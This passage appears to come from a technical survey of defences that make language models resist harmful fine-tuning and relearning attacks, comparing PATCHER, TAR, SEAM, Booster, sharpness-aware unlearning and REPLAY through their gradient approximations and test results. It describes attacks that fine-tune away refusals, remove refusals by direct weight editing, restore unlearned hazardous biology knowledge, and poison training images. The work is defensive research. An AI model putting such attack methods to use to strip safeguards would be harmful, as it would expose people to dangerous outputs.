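An upper bound above 1 does not show that the error is that large. Whether the bound is useful depends on the curvature of real language models, which PATCHER does not report. The limit on curvature could be small. *WinQ* (2026) trained a language model with its weights rounded to 4 bits and found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell below 10 in absolute value after 80,000 steps. But that measures curvature at one point, late in a different kind of training. The propositions require a limit that holds along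 the whole attack and in the region around it. *WinQ* also found higher curvature at weights partway between the original and rounded versions, so low curvature at a few checkpoints does not guarantee low curvature between them.

The optimiser is a bigger problem. The proofs assume plain gradient descent, but both of PATCHER's loops and the main test attack use AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that the relevant curvature for such optimisers is that of the preconditioned Hessian,

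$$P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2},$$

where $P$ is a diagonal matrix of those estimates. Where gradients are much smaller than 1, dividing by them makes this curvature much larger than the plain one.

According to *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026), Adam with its usual momentum setting becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest preconditioned curvature reaches about 38. At PATCHER's learning rate, training can therefore stay stable until the preconditioned curvature reaches 3.8 million. If the lemma held with preconditioned curvature in place of plain curvature, it would require that curvature to be about 35, roughly 110,000 times lower.

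Fine-tuning may stay well below the instability threshold. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that language models of up to 787 million parameters usually train close to this threshold, but not when the learning rate or batch size is small enough. PATCHER's simulated attack uses a small learning rate and batches of four examples. Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout pre-training. If it persists during fine-tuning, an attack amplifies shifts in the directions of negative curvature, and the first-order gradient underweights them.

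PATCHER could have estimated the curvature on its 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kalra and colleagues call direct measurement prohibitive for large language models, but Ramasinghe and colleagues track the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at billion-parameter scale with fewer than five Hessian-vector products per training step. They start each search from the previous step's result, because the direction of greatest curvature changes slowly.

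Measuring the gradient error directly would be more informative, but PATCHER does not do so in any experiment, including those in the appendix. *DRILL* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for training robots, includes this kind of check. It compares the exact metagradient with a truncated estimate on two problems small enough for exact differentiation, one of them with about 100,000 parameters, using 1,000 randomly chosen states for each of ten random seeds. It reports the cosine similarity, which would suit PATCHER better than $\sigma$ because AdamW largely cancels errors in a gradient's overall length.

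### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The developers taught the base model to follow instructions but not to refuse, then applied each defence. The test attack fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful examples from the Beavertails dataset, mixed with 800 school maths problems. A larger language model, Qwen3-Max, then scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows success rates on three sets of requests, averaged over five seeds. Among the defences, Vaccine trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, and Booster simulates a single attack step.

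| Defence | AdvBench | Beavertails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

TAR's poor result is weak evidence against its design. Its recipe for refusals ran for only 250 outer steps, while ordinary safety training and PATCHER each had 15,000 steps of refusal training, so the TAR model may have barely learned to refuse before it was attacked. Comparing PATCHER with ordinary safety training is fairer, because both used the same safe answers for the same number of steps and differed only in PATCHER's attack vector.

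Even that gap depends heavily on the judge. When Qwen3-Max scores the answers, the attack success rate against PATCHER, averaged over the three sets of requests, is 30 percentage points lower than against ordinary safety training. With four other language models as judges, the difference is only 3 to 6 points (with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, 16.9% for PATCHER and 21.6% for ordinary safety training). PATCHER still ranks first under every judge. A student who labelled 650 answers agreed with most of Qwen3-Max's verdicts, but the paper reports the agreement for each set of requests, not for each defence. A judge that scores one model's style of answer more harshly would distort the comparison without lowering the overall agreement much.

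PATCHER was also weaker when the attacker used other data. After fine-tuning on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 37.1%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on Toxic-DPO, it was 71.4%, compared with 76.1%. The average success rate ranged from 4.0% to 44.9% depending on the attacker's optimiser, and rose to 64.4% at the least favourable learning rate tested. When the attacker used a preference loss instead of ordinary prediction loss, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training. Like some of TAR's failures, these occurred because the attacks simulated in training differed from the actual ones.

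The training curves suggest that PATCHER slows the attack itself as well as changing the model's behaviour afterwards. In later rounds, the loss on safe answers rose more slowly during the simulated attack, even though each attack drew new harmful examples. The attacker's own loss also stayed higher than against ordinary safety training. The defender was not trained to slow the attack, because its gradient treats $\delta$ as a constant, so the slowdown must be a side effect of learning to refuse at $\theta + \delta$.

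PATCHER needs fairly little compute because it reuses the vector. The parallel version in the table simulates attacks and trains the model at the same time on separate GPUs.

| Method | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 hours | 35 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54 GB |
| TAR (250 outer steps) | 2.50 hours | 71 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 44 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 hours | 91 GB |

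The parallel version must use attacked weights from an earlier round, which makes its vectors even older. Its success rate was nearly the same on AdvBench (19.0%) but rose from 18.1% to 26.1% on Beavertails.

### Attack length and vector reuse

PATCHER gave little protection with a simulated attack of 50 steps. Resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew to 300 steps and only slightly after that. The paper cites the early improvement as support for the first proposition, since a longer simulated attack reduces the mismatch with the real one. But against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps shortens the gap only from 1,950 steps to 1,700, which lowers the linear bound by at most 13% whatever the constants are. Closing the remaining 1,700 steps should help much more, yet the gains became small soon after 300.

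The results fit better if we count harmful examples instead of steps. The simulated attack uses only harmful data, so 300 steps with batches of four cover 1,200 harmful examples. In the real attack, one example in five is harmful, so 2,000 steps cover about 1,600 harmful examples. The simulated attack reaches that number at 400 steps, close to where the improvement levelled off. Varying the mix of harmful and harmless data in the simulated attack would have tested this explanation, but none of the experiments did so.

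The developers also varied how long the defender keeps each attack vector. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence steps per vector | AdvBench | Beavertails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Changing vectors every 500 steps instead of every 200 made little difference, as the second proposition would suggest. At 1,000 steps, the setting in the main experiments, the success rate on AdvBench was about twice as high as at 200. Old vectors may not be the only reason. If the total stayed at 15,000 defence steps, a model that changed vectors every 200 steps would have trained against 75 different attacks instead of 15, and this variety alone could have improved resistance.

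### Short-horizon bias

Meta-learning researchers had already found that an inner loop can be too short. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used gradients to find learning-rate schedules that minimise a network's loss after a fixed number of training steps. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits for 20,000 steps, the final training loss was more than a thousand times as high with a schedule tuned for 100 steps as with one tuned for all 20,000.

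Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias. When gradients are noisy, the weights jitter in steep directions, and cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter and immediately lowers the loss. It also nearly stops progress in flat directions, which would have lowered the loss later. A schedule tuned for 100 steps therefore cuts the learning rate much too early. The fault was in the objective, so more accurate gradients would not help. They had already used exact derivatives through the inner loop and optimised the schedule thoroughly.

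A defender who simulates too short an attack has a similar problem, since the model learns to withstand the first few hundred steps but may not withstand later ones. But the bias Wu and colleagues describe requires both noise and uneven curvature. On a quadratic loss without noise, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step alone gives the best schedule overall. The defender's bias can arise without noise, because a shift in the weights can survive a short attack and disappear in a longer one even if the attacker's gradients are exact.

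PATCHER's tests don't show a strong bias of this kind. PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training stayed about the same as the real attack grew longer. But the attacks used a fixed number of examples, so extra steps only repeated the same data. The defence weakened when the attacker had more examples.

Wu and colleagues also warn against relying on poor optimisation. In some early trials, a schedule got stuck at settings that happened to work well over the long run, and optimising the short-run objective better would have made the results worse. Similarly, an exact hypergradient through 300 steps would help a defender resist a 300-step attack, but it could raise or lower resistance to a 2,000-step attack.

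Research on learned optimisers, where a small network decides how to update a larger one, has faced the same choice between long inner loops and accurate gradients. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) says researchers avoid exploding and vanishing gradients by making random changes to the optimiser's settings and comparing the resulting losses. These methods can work on short segments of training and still give an unbiased estimate for the whole run. Some researchers also lengthen the inner loop gradually, since starting with very long ones can make training unstable. A defender can't easily use random changes, because they would give a very noisy estimate for a model with billions of weights. PATCHER could lengthen its simulated attacks gradually without changing how it computes its gradient, and would need only a schedule of attack lengths.

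## SEAM and Booster (2024–2025): curvature from differences of gradients

TAR and PATCHER simulate long attacks but ignore how the attack Jacobian depends on curvature. SEAM and Booster simulate at most one step, but account for how the attacker's gradient changes near the released weights. Both compare gradients at two nearby points rather than computing a Hessian, so they need only ordinary training code. Like PATCHER, they protect a model's refusals. Sharpness-aware unlearning uses a similar calculation to make removed knowledge harder to relearn.

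### Estimating a Hessian-vector product

Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the gradient by about $\epsilon H v$, so

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The loss $L = \theta_1^2 \theta_2$ has gradient $(4, 1)$ at the point $(1, 2)$. For $v = (1, 0)$, the exact product $Hv$ there is $(4, 2)$. The last column gives the estimate when the computer keeps only three significant digits of each gradient.

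| Distance | Gradient at the shifted point | Estimate | Estimate after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.4, 1.21) | (4, 2.1) | (4, 2.1) |
| 0.01 | (4.04, 1.0201) | (4, 2.01) | (4, 2) |
| 0.001 | (4.004, 1.002001) | (4, 2.001) | (0, 0) |

A large distance gives a biased estimate because the Hessian itself changes along the way. At a very small distance, the two gradients differ by less than the rounding error. If the Hessian changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and rounding changes each gradient by at most a fraction $u$ of its length, the total error is at most about

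$$\tfrac{1}{2} K \epsilon + \frac{2u \lVert \nabla L \rVert}{\epsilon},$$

which is smallest at $\epsilon = 2\sqrt{u \lVert \nabla L \rVert / K}$. Both gradients also have to come from the same batch of data. Otherwise, the defender divides the random difference between batches by $\epsilon$ too, and at a distance of 0.001 this makes it a thousand times larger.

### SEAM's loss and its gradient

Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025). Unlike MLAC, SEAM is meant to make the model break when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary, benign answers. SEAM's central loss is the cosine between them:

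$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}.$$

If the cosine is close to −1, a step that lowers the harmful loss also raises the benign loss, so the attacker damages the model's general ability.

The cosine follows from simulating an attack of one very short step. A step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\, g_a^\top g_b$, so a defender who wants the benign loss to rise after the attack, but not before, should lower $g_a^\top g_b$. Minimizing the cosine does this without rewarding changes in the gradients' lengths.

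Lowering the cosine requires knowing how the two gradients change with the weights, which depends entirely on curvature. Let $\bar g_a$ and $\bar g_b$ be the gradients scaled to length 1, $c$ their cosine, and $H_a$ and $H_b$ the Hessians of the two losses. Then

$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{H_a \delta_a}{\lVert g_a \rVert} + \frac{H_b \delta_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert}, \qquad \delta_a = \bar g_b - c\,\bar g_a, \quad \delta_b = \bar g_a - c\,\bar g_b.$$

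Every term contains a Hessian, so a defender who treated the gradients as constants would get zero. The term with $H_a$ describes how changing the released weights alters the attacker's gradient, the effect that TAR's first-order approximation omits.

SEAM replaces each Hessian product with a difference of gradients:

$$\widehat{\nabla L_{\text{sd}}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon\delta_a) - g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_a \rVert} + \frac{g_b(\theta + \epsilon\delta_b) - g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b \rVert}\right).$$

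This takes four gradients per update. If $K_a$ and $K_b$ limit how fast the Hessians change near $\theta$, the error satisfies

$$\big\lVert \widehat{\nabla L_{\text{sd}}} - \nabla L_{\text{sd}} \big\rVert \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{K_a}{\lVert g_a \rVert} + \frac{K_b}{\lVert g_b \rVert}\right) + O(\epsilon^2).$$

The proof expands each shifted gradient one order further and uses the fact that $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ have norm at most 1. The bound is looser when a gradient is small, as the benign gradient may be in a well-trained model, and it doesn't include rounding error.

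Wang and colleagues add two other losses to the cosine loss. One raises the prediction loss on harmful answers, with a logarithm to keep it from growing too fast. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. In the main experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B for 500 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 benign ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The cosine loss had a weight of 0.01 and roughly tripled the training time.

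They also trained models on the cosine loss alone at several distances. At a distance of 0.000001, or at 0.01 and above, either the released model lost general ability or the attack damaged it less. Rounding could explain the failure at the smallest distance. If a shift of that length were spread evenly over Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion weights, each would have to change by about $10^{-11}$. That is less than a hundredth of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02, so most weights of that size would not change.

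This experiment comes closer to testing gradient accuracy than anything published on MLAC, TAR, MUDMAN or PATCHER, because it varied only the quality of the curvature estimate. Poor estimates clearly made the results worse, but that was to be expected for a loss whose gradient depends entirely on curvature. It doesn't show that TAR would benefit from a more accurate hypergradient.

### SEAM under weak and strong attacks

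In the main test, each model was fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives results after this attack, averaged over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers, and general ability is average accuracy on four benchmarks, where guessing gives roughly 25%.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
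|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The harmfulness scores are low after the weaker attacks because the model still refuses, and after the strongest ones because it produces strings of disconnected words, which the classifier rates as harmless.

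The cosine loss matters mainly against strong attacks. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight to a hundredth of the usual value, harmfulness after the attack at 0.0001 rose from 0.2% to 67.5%, while general ability stayed at 47.3%. At 0.00005, harmfulness hardly changed (3.3% instead of 3.1%), so the resistance there probably comes from the other two losses.

The SEAM paper counts a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. It reports that no attack in its main comparison achieved this, but some attacks in its other experiments did. Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% general ability, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6% with 35.5%. When the attacker used categories of harm missing from SEAM's training data, Llama-2-7B reached 11.7% with 49.7%. These failures are modest compared with the undefended versions, whose harmfulness was 77.4%,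 78.0% and 27.1% respectively.

Mixing benign data into the attack largely prevents the collapse. With 20% harmful examples, SEAM's general ability stayed at 50.8%, and its harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Ordinary fine-tuning also works normally. After training on sentiment classification, for example, the SEAM model scored 94.4% and the original 94.0%.

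SEAM suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The answers were still available to an attack that removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without following a gradient on harmful data. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. None of these tests measures whether relearning restores removed knowledge.

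### Booster and the normalised step

Huang, Hu and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Booster* (2024). If $L_a$ is the harmful loss and $n = g_a / \lVert g_a \rVert$ the direction of its gradient, they add to the usual training on refusals a penalty on how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would lower that loss:

$$R(\theta) = L_a(\theta) - L_a(\theta - \alpha n).$$

They first tried to maximise the loss after the step, but the loss grew so large that the model repeated a single word. Penalising the decrease in loss avoids this problem.

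The first-order version treats $n$ as a constant, which leaves a difference of two gradients:

$$\nabla R \approx g_a(\theta) - g_a(\theta - \alpha n) \approx \alpha H_a n.$$

This is the finite-difference formula again, multiplied by the distance, so Booster's "first-order" update consists entirely of curvature. The exact gradient has one more term, because changing the weights also turns $n$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert g_a \rVert}\, H_a (I - n n^\top)\, g_a(\theta - \alpha n).$$

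The matrix $I - nn^\top$ removes everything that points along $n$. By Taylor expansion, $g_a(\theta - \alpha n) \approx g_a - \alpha H_a n$. The first part, $g_a$, points along $n$ and disappears, which leaves about

$$-\frac{\alpha^2}{\lVert g_a \rVert}\, H_a (I - n n^\top) H_a n.$$

The missing term is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the part Booster keeps is proportional to $\alpha$. This is because, for small $\alpha$, the normalised step is already close to the best attack of that length, so changing its direction slightly makes almost no difference. The argument resembles Danskin's theorem.

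Without normalisation, the step is $\alpha g_a$ and the harmful loss decreases by about $\alpha \lVert g_a \rVert^2$. The gradient of this decrease is about $2\alpha H_a g_a$, but the first-order version gives only $\alpha H_a g_a$. The other half comes from the change in the attacker's step, which now varies in length as well as direction. Since the two gradients point the same way, doubling the weight of the penalty corrects the error.

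For a numerical check, take $L_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(9\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$ at $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 4)$, where the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and has length 5.

| Harmful step | Exact gradient of the penalty | First-order version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, length 0.1 | (0.485, 0.085) | (0.540, 0.080) |
| Normalised, length 0.01 | (0.0534, 0.0080) | (0.0540, 0.0080) |
| Unnormalised, learning rate 0.02 | (0.983, 0.158) | (0.540, 0.080) |

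Shortening the normalised step from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the relative gradient error from 11% to 1%. The unnormalised step is also 0.1 long, and with it the first-order version is a little over half as long as the exact gradient.

For small $\alpha$, the penalty is about $\alpha \lVert g_a \rVert$, so the defender looks for weights where the harmful loss is flat. A loss is also flat at its minimum, so the penalty does not distinguish a model that can't learn harmful answers from one that already predicts them well. Huang and colleagues found that Booster's model started the attack with a relatively low harmful loss, which then fell slowly. The penalty thus makes the loss harder to lower but does not remove harmful knowledge.

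Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B with small trainable adapters. The attack used 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify by sentiment. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after the attack.

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% |

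With a 10% harmful share, simulated steps of length 0.01 and 0.1 gave harmful answer rates of 4.7% and 8.3%, but a length of 0.5 gave 72.4%, more than twice the rate without the penalty. The short-step approximation may fail at 0.5, though Huang and colleagues also report that steps this long can make training unstable. Just 50 harmful examples were enough for the defender to bring the rate down to 5.1%, but with 20 it was still 54%.

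Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model against disturbed activations. Booster alone had the highest refusal rate after an attack, at 50%, but the combination scored best on an automated content filter. They tested only ten prompts, with one run per setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

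Sharpness-aware unlearning protects removed knowledge, which makes it more relevant to relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated attack with the worst small change to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, so the attacker tries to raise it. To first order, the worst change to the weights $\theta$ is a step of length $\rho$ in the direction of the gradient, $\delta = \rho \nabla \ell_f / \lVert \nabla \ell_f \rVert$. The defender computes the gradient at $\theta + \delta$ and uses it to update $\theta$.

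Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this attacker searches a fixed, bounded set, as Danskin's theorem requires, although a single step finds only an approximate maximum. Fan and colleagues describe their algorithm as leaving out second derivatives, but the gradient at the shifted point still contains curvature:

$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \delta) \approx \nabla \ell_f(\theta) + \rho H v, \qquad v = \frac{\nabla \ell_f}{\lVert \nabla \ell_f \rVert}.$$

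As with Booster, what the first-order version drops is of order $\rho^2$.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B, with $\rho = 0.01$ as the standard setting. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after fine-tuning on examples from the forget set. Guessing gives 25%. "SA" marks the sharpness-aware version of each method.

| Method | General accuracy (MMLU) | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
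|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO, SA | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference, SA | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU, SA | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The sharpness-aware versions relearned less in every test and lost little or no general accuracy. The gain was small for RMU, which changes only three layers. Fan and colleagues simulated changes to the first seven of the model's 32 layers, but a real attacker can change all of them.

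They also tried averaging over random changes to the weights instead of finding the worst one. For NPO, this kept accuracy to 35% after one pass through 20 examples, but accuracy rose to 58% after three, compared with 41% for the sharpness-aware version. Choosing the direction of the change therefore seems to matter against longer attacks. An explicit penalty on the gradient's length, which matches the sharpness-aware loss to first order, did little better than random changes, at 57%. Lang and colleagues use a connection between random smoothing and zeroth-order optimisers to explain why these imprecise optimisers can make unlearning harder to undo.

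The improvement was smaller on copyrighted text. For news articles, a score for reproducing the original wording fell from 58.3 to 0 after unlearning. Relearning raised it to 56.6 for the model unlearned with NPO and 51.5 for the one unlearned with the sharpness-aware version. For Harry Potter books, the original score was 99.6, and the scores after relearning were 67.5 for NPO and 58.4 for the sharpness-aware version.

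### How far local curvature reaches

These methods measure curvature very close to the released weights, and fine-tuning quickly moves beyond that region. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a full Adam step can change each of Llama-2-7B's weights by about 0.00002, which adds up to a distance of about 1.6 across all the weights. SEAM measures curvature over a distance of 0.001, and sharpness-aware unlearning simulates a change of 0.01. Much of Adam's movement may be in flat directions that hardly affect the loss, so this comparison may exaggerate the gap. But hundreds of such steps can take an attacker to weights where the Hessian is quite different, so even an accurate estimate at the released weights can be wrong there.

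Booster's results fit this explanation. As the attacker's dataset grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the share of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 50.9%. At Huang and colleagues' batch size and number of passes, the larger dataset extended the attack from 1,000 steps to 5,000. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from Booster's default settings against full-strength attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then tuned it against an attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. This lowered a 0-to-1 harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against a strong attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher whatever the settings.

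The evidence on removed knowledge covers only short attacks. None of the WMDP attacks in the table could have lasted more than 60 steps, even with one example per step. Accuracy for the sharpness-aware version of NPO rose from 30% with 20 examples to 55% with 60, but the extra examples also gave the model more to learn from, so distance is not the only possible cause.

SEAM seems to be an exception. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of up to 50,000 steps at low learning rates. The number of steps times the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight can move, and general ability correlates more closely with this product than with the number of steps.

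| Steps | Learning rate | Product | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 6.3% | 45.5% |
| 250 | 0.00005 | 0.0125 | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 2,500 | 0.000005 | 0.0125 | 9.7% | 40.5% |
| 12,500 | 0.000001 | 0.0125 | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| 250 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 25.7% |

The error bound for SEAM's gradient does not predict this, because it applies only near the starting weights. One possible explanation is that a collapsed model is hard to repair. Fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised the general ability of one such model only from 24.5% to 25.8%. If harmful fine-tuning collapses the model at any point, the damage would last even if the harmful and benign gradients later stopped opposing each other. Booster lacks this advantage because an attacker who gets past the flat region can keep lowering the harmful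 loss as usual.

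## Exact and near-exact hypergradients: Meta-Unlearning, REPLAY and implicit differentiation

Booster and SEAM measure curvature near the released weights, but an attacker's fine-tuning soon moves the weights away from there. An exact hypergradient includes the curvature at every step of the attack, so computing it requires the weights from every step, which can take up terabytes for a large model. REPLAY, an algorithm for differentiating through training, recomputes most of these weights instead of storing them. Implicit differentiation needs only the final weights, if the attacker's fine-tuning has converged. Meta-Unlearning, a method for image generators, reduces storage by simulating only a few attack steps.

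### Storing the attack

The exact calculation works backwards from the end of the attack, so the defender has to store the intermediate weights until the calculation reaches them. The first-order approximation needs only the attacker's current state. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 64 copies take up about a terabyte. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight, and the exact derivative has to pass through these too, which brings the total to about 3 terabytes at the same precision.

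A terabyte fits on disk, but writing the weights and reading them back at 5 gigabytes a second would take nearly seven minutes per simulated attack, and TAR updates its model 750 times.

Applying automatic differentiation to the whole attack at once would take much more memory, because the software would store the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues point out that even training on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, would then require terabytes. Differentiating one step at a time avoids this, since the defender can recompute a step's intermediate results from the weights at its start.

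Two other approaches avoid storing the path but are poorly suited to a defender. Forward-mode differentiation updates the derivatives as the attack proceeds, but its computing time grows with the number of variables it differentiates with respect to, which here are all the model's weights. Reversible training recovers each earlier state by running the optimiser backwards, but ordinary gradient descent isn't generally reversible, and rounding errors cause problems even for optimisers that are.

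### Recomputing states with REPLAY

If training is deterministic, a defender can delete a state and recompute it by repeating the steps that led to it. REPLAY does this recursively. It splits the attack into $k$ segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and works through the segments from last to first. To process a segment, it repeats the training inside it, again saving only $k$ states, and keeps splitting in this way until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those, deletes them and moves to the previous segment.

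For an attack of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and runs the attack $1 + \log_k T$ times in total. The table applies these formulas to a 64-step attack on a model with 8 billion weights. Its memory figures count only the weights, at two bytes each.

| Method | States stored | Memory for weights | Runs of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 64 | 1,024 GB | 1 |
| REPLAY, $k = 8$ | 16 | 256 GB | 3 |
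| REPLAY, $k = 4$ | 12 | 192 GB | 4 |
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 12 | 192 GB | 7 |

The memory savings are larger for long attacks. With $k = 8$, an attack of 4,096 steps needs 32 stored states instead of 4,096, or about 0.5 terabytes instead of 66, but requires five runs.

Differentiating through a training step also takes more computation than the step itself, because the step already contains a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a backward pass through a backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary one. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, an exact hypergradient through 64 steps with $k = 8$ would take roughly four to five times as much computation as the first-order version. The ratio may be higher in practice, because their implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic, which also doubles the memory figures above, and cannot use some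 specialised software that speeds up ordinary training.

Engstrom and colleagues say that REPLAY can compute exact metagradients for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps. The largest model in their experiments was Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, so training changed far fewer weights than the model contains. Differentiating through an attack that updates all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would be a considerably larger calculation.

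Using REPLAY to select training data for CLIP, a model that links images to text, roughly doubled the previous best method's improvement on a data-selection benchmark. Using it to select instruction data for Gemma-2B raised accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from 35.2% to 36.7%. In a third experiment, 50 updates to a learning-rate schedule with REPLAY matched the best result from a search over more than 1,000 schedules.

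None of these experiments concerns relearning, and there seems to be no published use of REPLAY against it. The algorithm would need little change, because its backward pass already computes the derivative of the outcome with respect to the state at every step, including the starting state. The derivative with respect to the starting state is the defender's hypergradient, which Engstrom and colleagues did not need because they were adjusting data and learning rates.

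### Metasmoothness

An exact gradient gives the slope at a single point, which can mislead if the outcome of training changes erratically from one starting point to the next. Suppose the outer loss after an attack depends on one starting weight $z$ as

$$f(z) = z + 0.1 \sin(100z).$$

Lowering the weight by 1 lowers the loss by about 1. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(100z)$, which oscillates between 11 and −9 and completes a cycle each time $z$ changes by 0.063. At $z = 0.0314$ the slope is −9, so a defender who follows the exact gradient raises the weight. Small enough steps reduce the loss, but only until the weight reaches the bottom of a nearby dip.

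Engstrom and colleagues call a training routine metasmooth if its outcome avoids this kind of behaviour. To measure it, they choose a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, train three times, and compare the slope between the first two outcomes with the slope between the last two:

$$S = \left| \frac{f(z + 2hv) - 2f(z + hv) + f(z)}{h^2} \right|.$$

A low value means the slope hardly changes. The test doesn't use a hypergradient, so errors in computing one cannot affect the result. In practice, they used a version that compares the trained weights instead of the loss. It checks whether each weight moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and gives more influence to weights that change more.

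The experiments used ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Standard training routines were not metasmooth. Wider layers, normalisation before the activation functions and a scaled-down final output made them smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. The smoother routines were easier to optimise with exact gradients.

A defender could run the same test with three simulated attacks. Making the attack smoother would be harder, because the defender controls the model's architecture but not the attacker's optimiser, learning rate or batch size. In a data-poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used exact gradients through a metasmooth routine to corrupt 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images also lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained in the ordinary way, from 92.8% to 82.6%. This suggests that a defender who differentiates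 through a smoothed attacker might gain some protection against an ordinary one, though this is untested for fine-tuning attacks.

TAR's model might be a particularly bad case for exact hypergradients because the attacker's loss jumps suddenly early in the attack, as Qi and colleagues observed. Two attacks that start from almost the same weights could end far apart after such a jump, so the exact hypergradient would change sharply between neighbouring points. Switching TAR to exact gradients might therefore have helped little unless the defender also kept the early steps stable.

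### Meta-Unlearning for image generators

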